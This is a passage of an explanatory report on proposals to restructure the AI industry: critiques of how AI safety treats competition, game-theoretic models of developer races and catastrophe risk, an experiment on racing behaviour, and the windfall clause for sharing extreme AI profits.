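# AI safety proposals to change the structure of the AI industry

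## What does it mean to say that AI safety takes competition for granted?

AI safety is the field of research and policy aimed at preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence, whether through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. It focuses largely on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, and on the more capable systems that might follow. People in the field broadly agree that competition raises the danger, because a company that fears losing to a rival has a reason to cut its safety work short.

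Some critics think the field of AI safety mistakenly treats rivalry between AI developers as fixed and asks only how a responsible developer should behave within it. Laws, ownership and investors' choices helped to produce this rivalry, and they could change it. To treat it as fixed is to *naturalize* competition. Several proposals do aim to change the competition itself, including promises to give away profits, public ownership, and legal limits on computing power. What they could achieve depends on why so few developers compete and what pushes them to hurry.

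### Frontier developers and the race between them

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains the most capable AI models of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Triolo (2025) describes American and Chinese companies as far ahead of everyone else in developing such models.

They are few mainly because training costs so much. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that for at least a decade the dominant method, deep learning, has performed steadily better with more data and computing power. Engineers measure a model's training compute as the total number of calculations used to train it, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb is to multiply the count of adjustable numbers in the model by the count of text fragments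 it trains on, then multiply the result by six. A model with a trillion such numbers and ten trillion fragments of text would need about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take roughly ten thousand or more specialised chips running for months.

Few organisations can pay for that. Even companies that want AGI differ widely in funding. Transformer's May 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI had raised around $2 billion across all its funding rounds and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. These sums were invested in whole companies and are not the price of one model, but they show how much a newcomer would have to raise. Public policy also already helps to decide who can compete at the frontier. In October 2022, for example, the US government restricted China's access to advanced chips. The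 industry's *market structure* is the number of developers, who owns them, how hard it is to enter and how much the winner gains.

A *race dynamic* is the pressure on each developer to favour speed over safety because rivals may get ahead. Suppose two firms, A and B, each have a new model almost ready for release, and three more months of testing would catch a dangerous fault. If both wait, they share the customers. If one releases at once while the other tests, the early firm takes most of the market. If both release at once, they share the customers again, but the fault does some damage to each. With made-up profits, A's listed first, the choice looks like this:

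| | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 10, 10 | 4, 15 |
| A releases now | 15, 4 | 8, 8 |

A earns more by releasing whether B waits (15 instead of 10) or releases (8 instead of 4). B faces the same choice, so both release and earn 8 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and formal models of AI races build on the same idea with more competitors and finer degrees of caution. The table leaves out the harm to people outside the two firms, which worries AI safety researchers most.

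Rendall and his co-authors expect a race to do damage by leaving less time to work out how to make advanced AI pursue the goals its makers intend, drawing money and people away from safety research, and encouraging secrecy, which makes public debate harder. They argue largely from incentives and past arms races. They also note that regulation can sometimes restrain such a "race to the bottom", but that this is difficult between sovereign states.

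If the early firm's reward were 9 instead of 15, A would do better to wait, provided it trusted B to wait as well. An adviser who took the original payoffs for granted could still urge A to test faster, or appeal to its conscience. A *structural proposal* would change the payoffs or which firms are competing. The critics say that AI safety mostly gives the first kind of advice. Their charge comes in three versions, which concern how the field explains the race, what remedies it offers, and whose interests talk of a race serves.

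### Moloch or capitalism

In May 2023 the sociologist Mark Carrigan published a short blog post, *Why do people who worry about the existential risks of AGI refuse ...*, whose full title names capitalism as the subject they avoid. The post objects to the way the field explains the AI race. Carrigan had been listening to a podcast interview with Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. Tegmark invoked Moloch to explain why companies keep racing towards something that could destroy everyone. Moloch is a god in the Hebrew Bible to whom people sacrifice children, and in online writing the name stands for competition that ruins everyone who takes part. Moloch "is tricking us into doing it", Tegmark said, and although people can see the trick, "we still have no choice but to fall for it".

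Carrigan found this "incredibly weird". Political economy and neoclassical economics both have explanations for why capitalist firms compete, but Tegmark used neither. Carrigan thought that at some points in the interview Moloch was just another word for capitalist competition, while at others Tegmark seemed to mean a real force at work in society, which obscured the motives of particular people. The choice of word matters for policy because nobody can regulate Moloch, whereas a company has owners, lenders and a legal charter, all of which someone could change.

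One interview is weak evidence about a whole field, and Carrigan claimed less in his post than in its title. He ended by asking readers whether they had seen other examples. He wrote of a "mythology" among digital elites but did not argue that the dangers of AGI are unreal, and he proposed no remedy.

The journalist Garrison Lovely took up the missing subject in a 2024 cover story for the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, drawing on interviews and correspondence with some three dozen people. Lovely described AGI as capitalists' ideal worker, one who needs no breaks or wages and will never join a union, which gives companies a commercial reason to want it. He described a conflict between trillion-dollar firms seeking power and profit and civil society groups with other values, and summed it up as "capitalism versus humanity". He took the risk of extinction seriously and complained that the left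 had neglected it. Lovely was writing about the industry as it stood, in which corporations ran all the leading laboratories, and did not claim that a socialist country would be free of the pressure to build AGI.

### Better behaviour inside the race

A critic could accept the field's explanation of the race and still object to its recommendations. Many familiar safety measures apply to one developer at a time, such as testing a model before releasing it, writing down in advance which results would halt a release, and employing a team to study how models go wrong. A and B could each adopt all of these and still face the same table. The measures might make an early release less dangerous, but developers would still be rewarded for releasing early.

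O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, makes a harsher form of this complaint in *The Politics of Superintelligence*, an essay in the magazine *Noema*. He argues that safety work inside the companies helps the race along. Safety teams "provide moral cover for rapid development", because routine regulation looks trivial beside a team that publishes papers on preventing human extinction. Meanwhile, each company justifies its hurry by pointing to rivals who might be less careful, until "speed becomes safety, and caution becomes recklessness". He writes that executives talk about AGI "as if technological development were a natural force rather than a human choice".

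O'Sullivan's main example is the failed attempt by OpenAI's board to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Many employees threatened to leave. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest funder, had no formal control over the board but offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Altman returned, and board members resigned. The episode shows how little an internal safeguard can do when staff and investors are free to leave, but it is a single case and doesn't show whether safety teams in general speed up or slow down development. O'Sullivan grants that the early theorists of superintelligence "clarified questions of control, ethics and long-term risk", and he does not say that safety research is worthless.

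People outside AI safety also take competition for granted. In a criticism of policymaking in general, the London think tank Chatham House (2023) listed the idea that AI development is "a race" among the entrenched assumptions behind AI policy, along with the belief that better AI always needs more data. It warned that policies built on such assumptions could raise the risks for some groups of people.

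### Whom the race story serves

In the ideological version, which goes further than the other two, the critics say that belief in a race, or in the importance of winning it, benefits the people who spread it.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the pursuit of AGI to a set of ideas they call TESCREAL. The letters stand for transhumanism (using technology to enhance human beings), extropianism and cosmism (two closely related hopes of settling space and creating "posthuman" minds), singularitarianism (the expectation of superhuman intelligence fairly soon), rationalism (an online community devoted to better reasoning), effective altruism (a movement to do the most good that evidence and reason allow) and longtermism (the view that effects on the far future weigh very heavily in ethics). Gebru's research institute, DAIR, describes their 2024 paper on a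 page called *The TESCREAL Bundle*. They argue that the drive to build AGI has roots in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition and produces systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power, "while using the language of 'safety' and 'benefiting humanity' to evade accountability".

Torres's complaint differs from Carrigan's and in one respect contradicts it. Torres told Hendrix (2024), in the podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that profit explains most companies well enough but is "only half of the picture, or maybe it's less than half" for AI companies. Torres said that Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind because they already believed superintelligence would be the pivotal event in history. Google bought the company in 2014, hoping to make money. Torres thinks AI safety grew out of the same movement as the leading companies. If so, AI safety advocates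 and these companies share their most important assumption, that AGI is coming and will decide humanity's future. Torres does not deny that investors want profits, and does not reject AI as such, and says it might help remedy some injustices.

In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Ozy Brennan partly agrees, saying the label can show outsiders what the sides in Silicon Valley's quarrels have in common. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, yet both assume that AI will largely determine the future and that minds descended from ours should spread across the stars. But Brennan objects that Torres goes from the premises of a conversation to the beliefs of everyone in it, as if "everyone who believes one of these ideas believes in all the rest", when plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Brennan also thinks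 the dispute is mostly about facts, because whether people put AI ahead of climate change depends on whether they expect it to cause extinction within thirty years, whatever their philosophy. This is a fair warning against inferring a person's motives from a label, but it doesn't settle how DeepMind or OpenAI came to exist, which is a question about a few founders and funders.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, has a narrower target, the story of a race between the United States and China. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) examined the risks of both race rhetoric and an actual race, and accepted that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes in strategy. He was blunter in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), which became a book chapter in 2026, writing that this story of two powers competing to dominate the world "began as,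 and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes the passage at length. Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that many of the story's prominent promoters stand to gain from it through investment, lighter regulation and influence.

In his account, there is a real race to AGI, but it is "between predominantly US-headquartered companies, and is being run against each other". He did not dismiss superintelligence, and he thought it plausible that the leading developer could at some point make its advantage permanent. Rendall and his co-authors point out that a fiction of this kind can come true if China hears it often enough and decides that it needs to race.

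The evidence that this story benefits those who tell it is quite specific. According to a Transformer article by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2024 a website funded by Andreessen's investment firm told Californians that SB 1047, a bill to require safety testing of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) records OpenAI using a similar argument against copyright rules. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of Stargate, a $500 billion computing project whose supporters justified it by the need to stay competitive.

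The evidence about China's intentions is weaker. The AI+ Initiative, China's main national AI plan, does not mention AGI, and the government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a state-led AGI project would need. But China's latest five-year plan includes exploring paths to general AI, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build it. Public plans are also poor evidence of what a government might be doing in secret.

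The Transformer article acknowledges that some who tell the story are "true believers with legitimate concerns", and several of these come from AI safety. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for tighter chip controls so that China would not build powerful AI first. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded two of the research organisations that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking about the race. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. Some people spread the story because they feared what losing would mean, so self-interest cannot be the whole explanation.

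### What a structural proposal can change

All three versions of the charge raise the practical question of which parts of the competition anyone could change. Five parts are candidates, and the table uses two firms to show what changing each one would do.

Beating B would be worth less to A if A had promised in advance to give away any extreme profits, or if its investors had accepted a cap on their returns. Ownership could also matter, since a government or a broad public might accept a three-month delay that A's shareholders would refuse. Merging A and B into one project would end the rivalry between them, while helping new laboratories would increase competition. A licensing law would restrict who may enter, so a firm with no safety record could not begin training a frontier model. A legal ceiling on training compute would limit how fast every developer may go, so A could slow down without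 losing the market to B.

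## How could the number of competing developers affect safety?

A third frontier developer might make the first two more reckless, because each would have another rival to beat, or it might change very little if the two already race as fast as they can. Economists and AI safety researchers have built mathematical models to work out which is more likely. In most of the models that vary the number of developers, adding developers increases the danger, but the reason differs between models, and the size of the effect depends on assumptions that nobody can check yet.

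### An early model with many teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ. It then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

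A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning against n − 1 rivals, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous, an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least as large as en. Adding teams can raise this chance because each team becomes less likely to win, and so expects to lose less by making its own AI dangerous. With μ and e both set to 1, two teams produce a disaster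 half the time and five teams 80 percent of the time.

Extra teams can make the race safer, however, if each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. The weakest teams then take the most risk, and a weak team is unlikely to come first in a large field. With e at 0.5 and μ at 5, for example, the formulas give a 3 percent chance of disaster for two teams and about 1.3 percent for five. Armstrong and colleagues thought these conditions were too narrow to justify splitting teams up, and suggested encouraging groups to merge.

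In this very simple model, the team with even the smallest lead is certain to win, and only the winner's AI can do harm. The teams also have no resource limits, whereas a real developer must decide how many of its limited chips and engineers to devote to safety.

### Racing for a prize that nobody should want

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide scarce resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays arrival. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes into speed. AGI then tends to arrive sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

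In the model, a firm can also expect to gain from reaching AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the race is so dangerous that reaching AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms still race.

For example, suppose that AGI has a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster, whoever builds it. In a disaster, every firm loses 200. Otherwise, the winner of the race gains 100 and the other firms get nothing. The expected payoff is then 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200, or −20, for the winner and −80 for each loser. All the firms would be better off if nobody built AGI, with a payoff of 0. But a firm that expects its rivals to continue would still rather win than lose, and dropping out would not protect it from a disaster.

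If there were fewer firms and the risk fell to 20 percent, winning would be worth +40. In this example, the value of winning becomes negative when the risk passes one in three, and the critical number of firms is the number that raises the risk to that level.

Dziuda gave the same explanation more plainly in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three authors work. Firms keep racing "because other firms are racing", and a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. The authors think this may explain why some executives warn publicly about AGI while spending billions on building it. A firm in this race could sincerely want rules that bind everyone, because it can't safely slow down alone. Executives who warn about AGI while racing to build it are therefore not necessarily acting in bad faith, though this doesn't show that any particular executive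 is sincere.

Consolidation into fewer firms, limits on resources, and a cautious public competitor each improve welfare in only some of the environments studied.

### Does a worse catastrophe deter anyone?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that not everyone would stop, however terrible the risk. A disaster harms the winner and the loser equally, so making it worse doesn't change how much better winning is than losing. If the harm from a disaster is ten times as large in the example above, winning is worth −740 and losing −800. Both are far worse than before, but winning is still better by 60.

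Tan's model has two players, which mainly represent the United States and China. If the winner takes everything, a player will deploy first as soon as p × v exceeds I, where p is the chance that the AGI is safe, v is the value of a safe AGI, and I is the cost of deploying it. For deployment to be worthwhile in itself, p × v would have to exceed I + (1 − p) × D, where D is the player's loss in the event of ruin. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", because players there deploy even though they expect to lose by it. A larger D widens this region without delaying deployment.

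The effect gets worse if each side thinks it is more careful than the other. Suppose a firm in the example believes that its own AGI would have a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster and its rival's a 50 percent chance. If a disaster means a loss of 200, the firm values winning 80 more than losing. If a disaster means a loss of 2,000, the difference rises to 260. The people most afraid of catastrophe therefore have the strongest reason to hurry, if they also trust themselves more than their rivals. Tan sees this reasoning in the public statements of Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk.

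Other writers draw nearly the opposite conclusion from shared catastrophe. The online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* objects to the standard picture of the race. The earlier example of firms A and B was a prisoner's dilemma, but it counted only their profits. Suppose that any early release also risks a catastrophe that would hit both firms, with an expected cost of 12 to each. Subtracting 12 from both firms' earnings wherever at least one of them releases early gives these payoffs, with A's first:

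| | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 10, 10 | −8, 3 |
| A releases now | 3, −8 | −4, −4 |

A does better to wait if B waits (10 instead of 3) and to release if B releases (−4 instead of −8). A's best move is to copy B, which makes this a "stag hunt", after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. Once both firms are waiting, or both are releasing, neither has a reason to switch alone.

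If losing the race is as bad as winning it is good, as the essay assumes, mutual restraint becomes stable once the probability of catastrophe exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the gain from winning and D is the harm of catastrophe. The threshold is 10 percent if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. But a leader who expects AGI to cure ageing and secure their country forever might value winning as highly as they fear catastrophe, which raises the threshold to 50 percent. Even in a stag hunt, each side needs a way to know that the other has stopped.

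*Against racing to AGI* also rejects the prisoner's dilemma, partly on the ground that racing makes an opponent more likely to race.

Tan and the essay can both be right because they address different columns of the table. Tan's argument covers the right-hand column, where the rival is going ahead anyway and the catastrophe cancels out when A compares its options. The essay's hope depends on the left-hand column, where A can still prevent the catastrophe by waiting. Tan accepts something close to this, and distinguishes a race already under way from a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which players choose whether to cooperate before the race starts. Whether developers are already stuck in the right-hand column is an empirical question that can't be settled by either argument.

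A one-off choice may also be the wrong way to think about a contest that lasts for years. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms watch each other and change speed whenever they like. Safety research advances steadily in the background. Nothing bad can happen until the more advanced firm gets ahead of it, after which the danger generally grows with the gap. What the firms do depends on how dangerous racing is:

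- When the danger is low, they race, and permanent restraint cannot last.
- In a middle range, racing and restraint are both stable, so much depends on what each firm expects of the other.
- When the danger is high, constant racing stops being stable, because the leading firm gains by pausing for a while even if its rival never does.

In one middle-range example, a leader whose rival never slows down earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit if it slows down and 0.3448 if it keeps racing. The leader therefore keeps racing for a gain of about 1.5 percent.

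Danger deters these firms and not Tan's because the leader's own speed determines the danger in their model, so the leader can make the world safer for itself for a time by pausing. In Tan's model, waiting does not reduce the danger. Both papers formally study only two players, and Tan says the cancellation would hold with more but does not work out the larger game. Their different results still suggest why the number of developers could matter. A firm with several close rivals can do less to reduce the danger by pausing, because another is more likely to move ahead in the meantime.

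Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest models for longer, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before anyone responds. Armstrong and his co-authors had found that the race was safest when no team knew any team's capability, including its own. But in their model, each team chose a safety level once and could not respond to its rivals' choices.

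### How much danger does one more laboratory add?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a model to estimate the size of the effect. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer spends a fixed 5 percent of its computing power on safety and chooses how to divide the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. A catastrophe at any developer ruins them all, and developers that finish earlier have a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

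Slowing down has a benefit and a cost. The labs reach each level of capability knowing more about safety, but they also spend more months exposed to dangerous systems. Gan measures danger as a hazard, the rate at which catastrophe strikes if it hasn't already. A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year adds up to a probability of about 11 percent. The "value of a month" is the total hazard that one more month of delay removes. A racing lab accepts the delay only if that value is at least

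Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The symbols mean the following:

- N is the number of labs.
- r is the monthly discount rate, the amount by which a lab prefers getting its money a month sooner. Gan sets it at 0.25 percent.
- κ measures how much a head start helps in winning the prize. At Gan's value of 0.075, or 7.5 percent a month, a lead of one year multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5.
- π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. It equals Π/(Π + NB), where Π is the prize and B is what each lab is worth without it. Gan sets Π at three times B.

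The formula comes from comparing what a lab gains and risks by finishing a month sooner. The lab gains r from getting its money earlier and κ(N − 1)π/N from better odds of winning the prize. It also increases the danger, but counts only 1/N of the increase because the other labs bear the rest. A month's delay must therefore remove hazard equal to N times the lab's gains before the lab will wait.

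With two labs, π is 3/5 and the hurdle is 2 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 1 × 0.6, or 5.0 percent a month. With three, π falls to 1/2 and the hurdle is 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3 percent. With four, π is 3/7 and the hurdle is about 10.6 percent. If a common rule sets one speed for every lab, the hurdle is only 0.25 percent. This is because some lab wins the prize however fast they all go, so speed earns the group nothing extra, and because the rule accounts for the whole hazard.

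| | Hurdle (percent a month) | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs racing | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Common speed rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In this model, a fourth lab adds less danger than a third, mainly because the labs reach the limit of how much they can devote to speed. That limit is 95 percent, since 5 percent goes to safety. Going from three labs to two lowers the probability of catastrophe by 22 percentage points, while having all three agree on a speed lowers it by 69.

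That comparison makes the common rule look too good, though. Spending only 0.06 percent of computing power on capability research nearly stops it, and the takeoff lasts almost six years. If the rule is allowed to delay arrival by at most a year, the probability of catastrophe falls only to 47 percent, not much lower than when two labs race without any rule.

The percentages are illustrative, not forecasts. Gan took two inputs, the 75 percent for three labs and the 18-month takeoff, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that three racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research and chose κ to make the formula produce that result. At that speed, a month is worth 8.3 percent. Discounting and the shared hazard account for only 0.75 percent, so rivalry over the prize must account for the rest. The model shows how strong the rivalry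 would have to be for labs to behave this way, but it provides no independent evidence that the rivalry is that strong.

These results depend heavily on two further assumptions. Gan assumes that the industry's total hazard at any common speed is the same however many labs there are, so each lab's share shrinks as labs are added. If each lab instead brings its own fixed amount of hazard, the hurdles for two, three and four labs become about 7.5, 8.3 and 8.0 percent. A fourth lab would then make the others race slightly less hard, but it would also add its own hazard, and total risk still rises with the number of labs in the cases Gan calculated, which go up to five. Gan also assumes that safety knowledge grows with time. Without that growth, delay would only lengthen the exposure to hazard, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down.

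Gan also ran a lower-hazard case, in which three racing labs have a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75. Their hurdle drops to 1.7 percent a month, and a common rule cuts the risk to 3.8 percent. The rule is still worth having, but it removes 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69. Gan gives these results only for three labs, so they don't show how much risk a fourth would add in this case.

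The main cause of racing is also different in the lower case. At 75 percent, rivalry over the prize accounts for about 65 percent of the difference between racing and a common rule, averaged over two methods of calculation. At 25 percent, it accounts for 44 percent, and most of the difference comes from labs ignoring the danger they impose on one another. A policy that only shrank the prize would therefore do relatively less good if AI is less dangerous than in the main scenario.

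If the risk is below about 11.8 percent, no value of κ fits the assumption that labs spend half their computing power on capability research. Surveys of AI researchers put the median risk at 5 to 10 percent. Gan points out that the model's figure should be higher than an ordinary estimate because it is conditional on a full-speed takeoff, but people who accept the survey figures still have reason to be wary of the calibration.

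### When only one developer slows down

In Gan's main scenario, one developer's restraint lowers the risk of catastrophe, but by much less than a common rule would. If one of three labs cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of computing power. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction expected if the rule bound all three labs.

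Small acts of restraint may achieve even less. When all labs are moving at about the same speed and one becomes slightly more cautious, its rivals slow down only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what a lab is worth without it, where N is the number of labs. That threshold is 3 times with three labs and 8 times with four. If the prize is smaller, the rivals speed up. More competitors therefore make it harder for one lab to get the others to slow down by being cautious itself.

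Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. In their model, a firm that can convincingly commit to moving slowly leads its competitors to slow down too, and everyone may end up better off. The commitment has to be convincing because rivals would have little reason to slow down if the firm could quietly speed up again. Gan finds that a voluntary promise by all the labs to keep to a common speed would not hold, since each would gain by breaking it.

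Developers have started to talk about slowing down together. In September 2026 Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis soon said they supported the idea. On 29 September Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to set up internal safety controls and outside audits. The accord doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, and it includes no penalties.

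Gan's model suggests that such an agreement could help, but less than its signatories might hope. If every lab raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the racing labs would also raise the share devoted to capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. Removing one of the three labs would have roughly the same effect. If the labs devoted the same 25 percent to safety but moved at a common speed, the probability would be about 4 percent. The calculation does not cover how well the audits would work.

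### Testing the race on people

These results all come from equations about perfectly calculating players. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested 338 people recruited online in a simple race game. Participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology, and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and also earned more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, or the two split it if they tied.

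Choosing Unsafe also raised the risk of a setback, in which a player who won or tied could lose everything they had earned in the game. The probability of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the pair.

The two main predictions that the researchers had registered in advance both failed. People did not choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and a separate test of each person's appetite for risk did not predict how they would play.

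The researchers then looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent just had. Among players who were level and had just played Safe themselves, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. Players who had fallen behind also seemed more willing to take risks, which gave the paper its title, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the fullest analysis, the effect of being ahead or behind was barely statistically significant when the researchers accounted for each person's first move, and not significant when they didn't.

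Fernández Domingos and Han describe these patterns as associations, not proof of cause, despite the word "drives" in their title. They found the patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them. The tendency to copy an opponent fits the stag hunt better than the prisoner's dilemma. But it supports the stag hunt only weakly, because the payoffs in each round of the experiment were closer to a prisoner's dilemma, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it.

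The experiment cannot show whether changing the market would make people more careful, because every participant faced exactly one rival and competed for the same prize. To test whether extra developers add danger, researchers would have to repeat the race with three or four players and compare how often they choose Unsafe.

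## Can a promise to share or cap profits slow a race?

A company could make winning the race less valuable to itself by promising to give away extreme profits or by capping its investors' returns. Researchers at Oxford worked out a detailed version of the promise in 2020, and OpenAI tried a cap from 2019 to 2025.

### How the windfall clause works

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed a contract that an AI company would sign voluntarily, long before it made very large profits. The other party would be a "distributor", an organisation that receives the company's payments and spends them for the public good. The company would owe very little unless its annual pre-tax profit passed about 1 percent of gross world product, the value of everything the world's economy produces in a year. O'Keefe and colleagues call such a profit a windfall, and they found no company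 in history that had earned one. Apple's profit in 2018 was about 0.06 percent of world output, and only the oil company Saudi Aramco was above 0.1 percent.

A "windfall function" sets the amount owed. The one below, from the original proposal, is an illustration. It works like income tax, with each rate applying only to the profit inside its bracket.

| Annual profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this bracket that the company gives away |
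|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In the paper's example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 percent of the next $2,412 billion (about $24 billion), and 20 percent of the remaining $2,320 billion ($464 billion). The total is about $488 billion, or just under 10 percent of the company's profit.

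The 1 percent bracket would raise little money, but it would get both sides used to the payments and help show a court that the company had meant to be bound. Measuring profit against world output keeps the threshold sensible if AI makes the economy much larger.

The proposal leaves open who should receive the money, but sketches three possibilities. A panel of experts could make grants to the projects that improve welfare most cheaply. A trust could hold the money with every living person as an equal beneficiary. Or a fund could pay for AI projects that serve the United Nations' development goals.

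Company directors in the United States must act in the company's interests, so a shareholder might sue to stop a gift of $488 billion. O'Keefe and his co-authors looked mainly at the law of Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies. Its courts usually defer to directors' business judgement but expect donations to be reasonable, and they have used the limit on tax-deductible gifts, 10 percent of a year's taxable income, as a guide. O'Keefe and his co-authors argue that a court should judge the clause by its expected cost on the day the company signed it. They compare it to stock options, which a young company can grant cheaply and which may later be worth billions. Shareholders would also have only about three years after the signing to challenge the clause.

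To show how small the expected cost could be, they imagined a company in 2019 with a 1 percent chance of earning the windfall in the example and then owing $488 billion a year from 2060. With future money discounted at 10 percent a year, the promise would cost about $65 billion if the windfall were certain, so at a 1 percent chance it costs about $650 million. In return, the company might gain goodwill, hire researchers more easily and face less political hostility.

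That argument gets weaker as the windfall gets closer. At a 20 percent chance, the same promise would cost about $13 billion, and more if the payments began before 2060. The clause is therefore cheapest to sign, and easiest to defend in court, when a company is unlikely to earn a windfall. The paper acknowledges this problem and calls the project time-sensitive.

### Sharing the money and slowing the race

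O'Keefe and his co-authors proposed the clause mainly to share the wealth. They worried about mass unemployment, extreme inequality and the political power that so much money would bring, and they did not list slowing a race among their reasons. Other people added that aim. In *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* (2023), a critic who writes as Larks described weakening race dynamics as one of the clause's primary motivations.

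The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* objects that the clause would start sharing wealth only after AI had concentrated it to an extreme degree. O'Keefe and his co-authors accepted that the clause would leave control of AI in private hands, and also supported taxing windfalls. But they thought companies might agree to the clause sooner than governments would agree on a tax, and that a distributor could spend the money worldwide, whereas a national tax would mostly benefit one country.

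The two aims also conflict. The authors argue that the clause wouldn't discourage innovation much, because windfalls are too unlikely for it to greatly affect companies' incentives. If that is right, the clause can't do much to slow a race either.

They also wanted a company always to keep more money when it earns more, so that it would have no reason to hide profits. In the first payoff table in this report, firm A earned 15 by releasing its model early and 10 if both it and firm B waited. If a clause took half of everything above 10, A would keep 12.5 from an early release and would still choose it. A would make the same choice under any windfall function that lets a company keep more when it earns more. Such a clause can change A's choice only if A is weighing profit against something else, such as a disaster that would hurt A too, or if A cares who receives the donations.

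### Would companies sign, and would it make them safer?

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added both of these considerations to the racing model by Armstrong and his co-authors. In that model, "enmity" is how bad a firm considers a rival's victory, with 1 as bad as a disaster. The paper added a "donation enmity", d, which measures on the same scale how bad a firm thinks it is for the money to go to the chosen causes.

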